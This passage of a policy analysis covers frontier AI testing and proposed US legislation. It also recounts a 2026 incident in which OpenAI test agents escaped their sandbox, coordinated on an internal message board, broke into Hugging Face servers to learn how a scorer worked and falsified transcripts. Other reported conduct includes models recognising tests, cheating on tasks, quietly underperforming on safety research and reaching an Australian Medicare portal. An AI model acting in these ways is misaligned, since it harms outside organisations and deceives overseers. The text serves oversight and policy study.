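Voluntary testing can start quickly. The administration went from an executive order to a finished framework in about two months, while the Illinois audit requirement will take effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. Officials can also revise an agreement without going back to a legislature. That matters because, within a year, models may be able to complete hacking tasks several times longer than they can now.

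Governments also know things that private testers don't. An intelligence agency can compare a model's abilities with those of the foreign hackers it tracks, and judge whether a flaw the model finds would endanger a military network. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use such information.

The third advantage is cooperation. Developers have given testers models without safeguards and let them read chains of thought, and the testers' findings have helped the companies fix weaknesses. A company that feared a penalty might hand over only what the law specified and have its lawyers review every answer. It is uncertain how much weight this deserves, because companies also cooperate voluntarily to avoid stricter rules. A mandatory system would not have to end informal cooperation either, since banks and airlines talk to their regulators every day.

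Voluntary testing is weakest when a developer expects a bad result, because the developer can decline the test, shorten it or release the model anyway. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if reviews are too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target. Bills that would make outside testing mandatory would address refusals but would not by themselves improve the tests.

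The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the order's goals and making two changes. It mainly criticises the order for having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres do technical work for the government under long-term contracts, and several already work with the agencies that the order puts in charge. They have no financial stake in the result because developers don't fund them. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

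The second proposal addresses the order's lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a company left out might reasonably ask why. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Publishing the criteria would take little effort and expose no secrets, so there is no good reason to wait. The research centres would also help, but they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays many of them. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the order allows at most 30 days. Neither proposal would extend the order to biological risks or help with a developer that refuses to take part.

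### Short, late and imperfect tests

Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, which was too little time to draw firm conclusions. UK AISI also ran short of time and couldn't finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks, so it had to rely on simpler tests.

Some abilities appear only in long tests. In a separate test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. A one-day test would have recorded a failure, and a three-day test would have left little time to change the setup and try again. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power also changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

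Most tests also happen late, when training is almost over and the developer's staff may already be using the model. OpenAI deployed Astra internally before releasing it, first under restrictions and then more widely. If an outside tester finds a serious fault in the last week before launch, the developer can add a filter quickly, but retraining the model could delay the launch by months. Evaluators with continuous access to the company could raise the problem earlier.

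A high score can also be misleading, because a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have an ability it lacks. UK AISI looked for cheating, which it defines as completing a task through unintended or unauthorised means, and found attempts by every model it checked. Asking the models did not reliably reveal the cheating, so testers have to examine what a model did in each run as well as its score. That takes up still more of a short testing period.

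The tests themselves can cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute acknowledged that agents had acted against real people and organisations, and it has since changed its security. A law that required many more tests would also have to set security standards for testers, or the added tests could cause some of the incidents the law was meant to prevent.

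### Models that recognise a test

In one of Apollo's experiments, Astra produced no false data in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. Normally, a tester could be fairly confident from this result that the model falsifies data in less than about 0.015 percent of such runs. If the probability p of falsification in each run were higher than that, the chance of seeing no case, (1 − p)^20,000, would be below 5 percent.

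The calculation assumes that the model treats a test like real work. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the written reasoning of 50.6 percent of Astra's samples at its maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it found them in 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way. More runs wouldn't solve the problem, because testers can learn little from 20,000 recognised tests about how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

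UK AISI had the opposite worry, that the 12 percent figure from its hacking simulations might overstate the danger. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was fake, and it might have attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they took unauthorised actions in it. A model that behaves badly when it believes its environment is simulated is therefore dangerous if it can make the same mistake. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

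One way to reduce the problem is to build tests from real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each taking the final step. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of its runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. It received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence that Astra improved on Sol than a purely artificial test could give. However, OpenAI can count only the awareness that a model writes down, and Transluce's experiment suggests that newer models can respond to who is asking without mentioning it. Outside testers also can't easily copy the method, because they don't have the company's records of past work.

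A model may also do worse work for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when the stated aim was to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

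The study shows that the description of a task can change a model's score by more than a third, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this effect. A tester who sees only the final score could mistake a model that is holding back for one that lacks the ability. The study did not show that Astra holds back on tests of dangerous abilities.

UK AISI had tested for related behaviour before Astra's release. It placed the model in a simulated AI company, asked it to help with safety research, and found no sabotage and very few refusals. The institute noted that its test covered a narrow range of behaviour. Poor work is also harder to recognise than sabotage because it looks like an honest failure. The OpenAI employees who saw Astra abandon working solutions had probably worked with the model for much longer than any outside tester.

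## Bills that would require outside testing and let government block a release

Under the voluntary agreements, a developer can release a model even if it does badly in government testing. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require outside evaluation and let the government block a release. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure laws suited a time when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, and takes the FAA as his model. Members of Congress drafted bills with some of the same features in 2026, and OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind proposed their own plans.

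### Anthropic's proposal

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the legal terms. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the example run would exceed it. The spending test would cover a lab with billions from investors but no sales, which SB 53 treats as small.

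The developer would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each markedly more capable model, and a risk report every six months. The report would also cover models used only in-house if they are substantially riskier than the ones the developer sells. Readers of the public version should be able to reach about the same conclusion as someone who has seen all the evidence. Anthropic's heavy redactions to the evidence in METR's October assessment suggest that the company would struggle to meet this demanding standard.

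Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with an outside evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models, and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It could criticise the developer publicly but not reveal trade secrets.

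The security rules would apply during and after training. Developers would have to protect their weights, training machines and internal development processes from outsiders and their own staff, hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike under SB 53. But loss of control would count only if it caused death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face a month later would probably not have qualified.

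The power to block models is less settled than Amodei's essay suggests. The proposal offers lawmakers a range of options, in which a government agency could act on four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

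The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The third ground could soon matter in practice. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and an agency could treat a testing period that short as a reason to hold back the developer's next model.

Anthropic also lists protections against political favouritism. Lawmakers could make the regulator go to court to impose any penalty, forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A drawback of the second protection is that the regulator could not act directly on a danger that an intelligence agency knew about but the evaluator had missed.

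The proposal would not give the agency power to stop a training run. Its penalties apply to "deployment", and the text does not make clear whether that includes a developer's own use of a model. Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he proposed limiting the speed of development.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Anthropic's proposal resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to certify one. An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval of a design before airlines can fly passengers in it, whereas an AI developer may release a model unless the agency has intervened. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in January, an evaluator reviews it in February, and the developer releases a much stronger model in March. The developer must publish its own test results with the release, but the next outside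 review might not come until August.

Aircraft inspectors also have a definite standard to test against. A wing must carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and inspectors can bend a test wing until it breaks. AI testers can count how many hacking tasks a model completes, but nobody knows what count corresponds to an unacceptable chance of a disaster. Unlike a wing, a model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

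The bigger difference is that an AI model can do serious harm before it leaves the laboratory, while an aircraft still in the factory can do little. The model can break into other companies' servers or help build its successor, so a check just before release comes too late for some of the risks that Anthropic lists. And while the FAA can ground every aircraft of one type, no agency can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

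The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that someone other than the manufacturer should check a dangerous product and be able to withdraw it. Amodei says the analogy fits only the current stage. He thinks later systems may resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need stronger measures.

### The House bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have required large developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It also gave CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, though only to write voluntary standards. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill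 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that outside auditors would have examined the leading developers twice a year. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

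Obernolte introduced a similar bill on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The heaviest duties begin above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

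Companies in that top tier must hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private firm that reports at least every six months. The verifier must judge whether a company's own rules are good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed them. The verifier must also assess the company's internal use of its models.

The bill defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible principle but nearly impossible to apply at present, because no existing test can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in 100 chance. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model would pass at the lower probability, where the expected loss is $10 billion, but fail at the higher one, where it is $100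 billion.

Separately, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined on the same scale as in SB 53. The order could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, so it could stop a training run. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

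This power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, according to Anthropic, excludes most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

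### The Senate draft and OpenAI's request

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill but have not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters learned from aides and a lobbyist. A duty of care would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws.

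A later Reuters story, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. A duty that applies to design would affect development, even if the government could block a model only at release. The duty would also be vague until officials or courts decided what counts as reasonable.

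In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) considered this bill the most likely route to a federal law in 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress. On 7 October the Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

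On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass AI safety rules before it adjourned. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the requests: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring of models for misalignment, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory alignment tests as a condition of deployment. The monitoring and notices could begin during training, when the July break-in happened.

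Under the blueprint that OpenAI published in June, the evaluator could not block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Without an outside veto, the proposal would add a compulsory test to what leading developers already do, but the company would still decide whether to release its model.

| | Outside tester | Power to block | Reach before release | State laws |
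|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Independent evaluator, regularly | Options for an agency or a court | Risk reports on internal use; security during training | Preempted only by an equally strict federal law |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private firm, at least every six months | Emergency orders | Orders can stop training and internal use | Preempted on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
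| Senate draft | Undecided | Yes, with appeal to a federal court | Duty of care in design | Preempted |
| OpenAI's request | Independent assessment under common protocols | Alignment tests as a gate | Monitoring; notice when a model evades controls | States act first, then Congress adopts a national rule |

### An agency or licensed firms

Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the second design "regulatory markets". The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in 2019. They expected competing private regulators to find better methods than a single agency could.

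A government agency has no customers to please, and it can use classified information. But Congress can cut its budget. The June draft proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, which is less than the cost of one leading training run. An agency with too few experts also comes to rely on the company it inspects. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

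Private firms can hire faster and pay more, but they depend on the companies they judge for income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The market for AI verification would be much smaller. If five developers qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier and a verifier worked for two of them, it could lose half its income by angering one.

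The bill has some good defences against this. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments and revoke licences. A verifier whose client turned out to be unsafe could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. That rewards candour, but it may lead verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations.

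The bill still lets the developer choose its verifier, and it makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without some immunity, but this much leaves the threat of losing the licence as almost the only discipline on verifiers. Anthropic's proposal has a better answer to the first problem. The government could rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, and pay them from a common industry fund, so that they would have little to gain from leniency.

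In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a third design, an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public must join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

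An AI body modeled on FINRA would have steady funding, and developers could not shop around for an easy inspector. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm can dominate it, but an AI equivalent might have fewer than ten important members, each with a strong interest in the rules. Whether it covered training and internal use would depend on the rules those members accepted and on how hard the government pushed them. A law would also have to make membership compulsory, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

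Senate negotiators also disagree over who should test the models, which Stan identifies as the main dispute. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

### Federal law and state law

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of testing rules could force it to repeat similar work in different formats. That burden is mostly hypothetical so far because the laws in California, New York and Illinois largely match.

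Opponents fear that Congress will remove state protections and put little in their place. The June draft gave them reason to, because it would have displaced a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly, covering only rules on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws such as negligence. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the disclosure and verification rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in comments that Capitol Releases published.

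But this preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. California could no longer require auditors embedded in AI companies, one of the ideas in Newsom's September order, although it could probably still require kill switches. States also could not require incident reports about any AI model, while the federal duty that replaces theirs covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer of the example run might therefore not have to report incidents to anyone. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and courts would have to decide whether the word "new" spares laws already in force.

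States have also been useful to Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes them as laboratories for different kinds of AI law. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including its limits on note-taking. A permanent ban on such state laws would end these experiments while auditing methods are still immature.

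OpenAI accepts having state laws first and a national law later, which it calls reverse federalism. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state law alone unless the federal rules are at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, and even then to preempt only the functions the federal law takes over. It also says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's approach to preemption is better because states would give up a power only after something had replaced it. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold alone would keep it from being as strict as Anthropic's proposal.

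### Delay, large firms and published weights

Amodei's essay contains a good argument against his own analogy. He complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new medicine and warns that AI will overwhelm them with drug candidates. Similar delays for AI models would hold back useful ones for years. Neither Anthropic's proposal nor the FRONTIER Act would cause such delays, because developers could release models without waiting for approval. However, a dangerous model may then be on sale for months before an outsider examines it.

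Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could have 18 months or more before they must hire a verifier. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times as long over 18 months. The bill's emergency power would apply immediately, but before then the Secretary would have to use it without verifiers' reports.

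Large companies might welcome these rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to follow. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The revenue and spending thresholds address much of this concern, since a startup would have few or no obligations. But the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a lab that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier. Anthropic's proposal would apply to companies that meet either threshold, which would cover such a lab without adding any burden on small firms.

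An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be less effective once a model's weights had been published. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and it would have little effect on copies abroad. The only check that works for an open-weight model is one before publication, and neither Anthropic's proposal nor the House bill requires an outsider to complete one. Such a requirement would slow down open developers more than closed ones. That difference is justified for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because an open developer, unlike a closed one, cannot fix a mistake after release. It would be hard to justify for the many open models far below the frontier, which these proposals do not cover.

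### Misuse of the power to block

A government that can block a model could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to help one it favours. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security chief but does not need that official's agreement. A company could ask the Secretary for a hearing on a provisional order, but until a final order followed, it could go to court only on constitutional grounds. A baseless order could keep a model off the market for 45 days, long enough for a competitor to take the company's customers.

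The government can restrict a model even without these bills. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, without a statute written for the purpose. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and carry the burden of proof at the hearing. A federal court would review a final order and could set it aside if it was arbitrary. An official could still try to avoid these requirements by giving a different reason for the restriction.

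Anthropic's version protects companies better, because the agency might have to persuade a judge before imposing any penalty, with temporary measures allowed only when the danger was imminent. It would also slow the agency down when the agency was right. The House bill could keep its faster process and add Anthropic's requirement that equally capable models face the same standard. A company singled out for its politics would then have a specific rule to cite in court.

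## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test

The power to block a model's release can't prevent harm the model does before release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's customers had no access to the main model involved, which the company says it never intended to release. The break-in is therefore good evidence on whether a model can do serious harm before anyone buys a product based on it.

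The break-in did real but limited damage. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) relays Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A person who did this could go to prison, but the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The incident shows that a model under test can harm outsiders, but not that one can cause mass casualties. An intruder with the same access and worse aims could still have done much more damage.

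Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The behaviour behind the attack began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in that service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and began answering them. By 26 May agents were using the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

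OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied it and earned the reward, which made such cheating more likely. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but decided the test could continue. On 4 July heavy agent activity took the service down, and staff investigating the outage found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the holes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

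The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' agents, as is usual in capability tests. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

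On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. Hugging Face found the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only after an alarm about other activity inside its own network. It made the connection on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

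Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and that only a few employees used. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI has changed its description of the main model. Its July statement, quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, called it a "pre-release model", but the August report describes a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The difference could matter under the EU's AI Act, which applies less clearly to a model that the company doesn't mean to sell.

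### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an independent AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

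They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group, though at least one refused.

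The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Each task required an agent to retrieve a piece of data as proof of a successful hack, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate that data without hacking anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

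About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, not people. All the examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler ones. Any future inspector would depend on the same kind of records and could be misled by them.

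OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, or look into the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's network. They had no access to the main model. The three investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they relied heavily on AI for the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

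In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that a report couldn't be independent when future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents, with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI did let the team return twice for more data, and the published findings are unflattering to the company. The public also learned things from them that it would not otherwise have known. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator recalls reading that agents were leaving notes for each other and assuming this might be a garbled account of something routine.

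METR wants such investigations to become normal practice. It has asked companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would cover how an agent's motives arose in training, one of the subjects off limits at OpenAI.

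### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered an earlier break-in while reviewing its records after the one in July. On 18 June, one of its models had reached four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files.

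Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) traces what happened next from Australian press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff read it on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. The government told the public on 24 September. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

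In a notice to Australian organisations on 24 July, Australia's cybersecurity agency described the Hugging Face incident as a sign of emerging risks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). When it issued the notice, the agency did not know that an OpenAI model had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia. If OpenAI found the breach on 15 August, 58 of those days passed before discovery and 26 came after. SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, so even a law that covered this breach would have shortened only the last 26 days. The first 58 could have been shorter only if OpenAI had watched its agents more closely.

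### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Florida's June suit instead concerns ChatGPT, a product already on sale, and includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

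Bonta relies on two general laws, and neither requires him to show that anyone bought a defective product. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and he argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Nuisance may be harder to prove than deception, because the attack damaged one company and some of its customers, and the danger to everyone else lies mostly in what future agents might do.

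The court has yet to rule. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of target, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far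 larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it works. Those changes could restrict OpenAI's future tests more than SB 53 does.

General law can therefore apply to AI development, and the state's investigation seems to have uncovered previously undisclosed incidents. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the deception claim depends on promises OpenAI made, so a developer that promised less would be less exposed to such a claim. Laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

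Officials can also describe a test as if it were a product launch. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are demanding answers and describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had not released the model, so most product rules didn't apply.

### What could have stopped it

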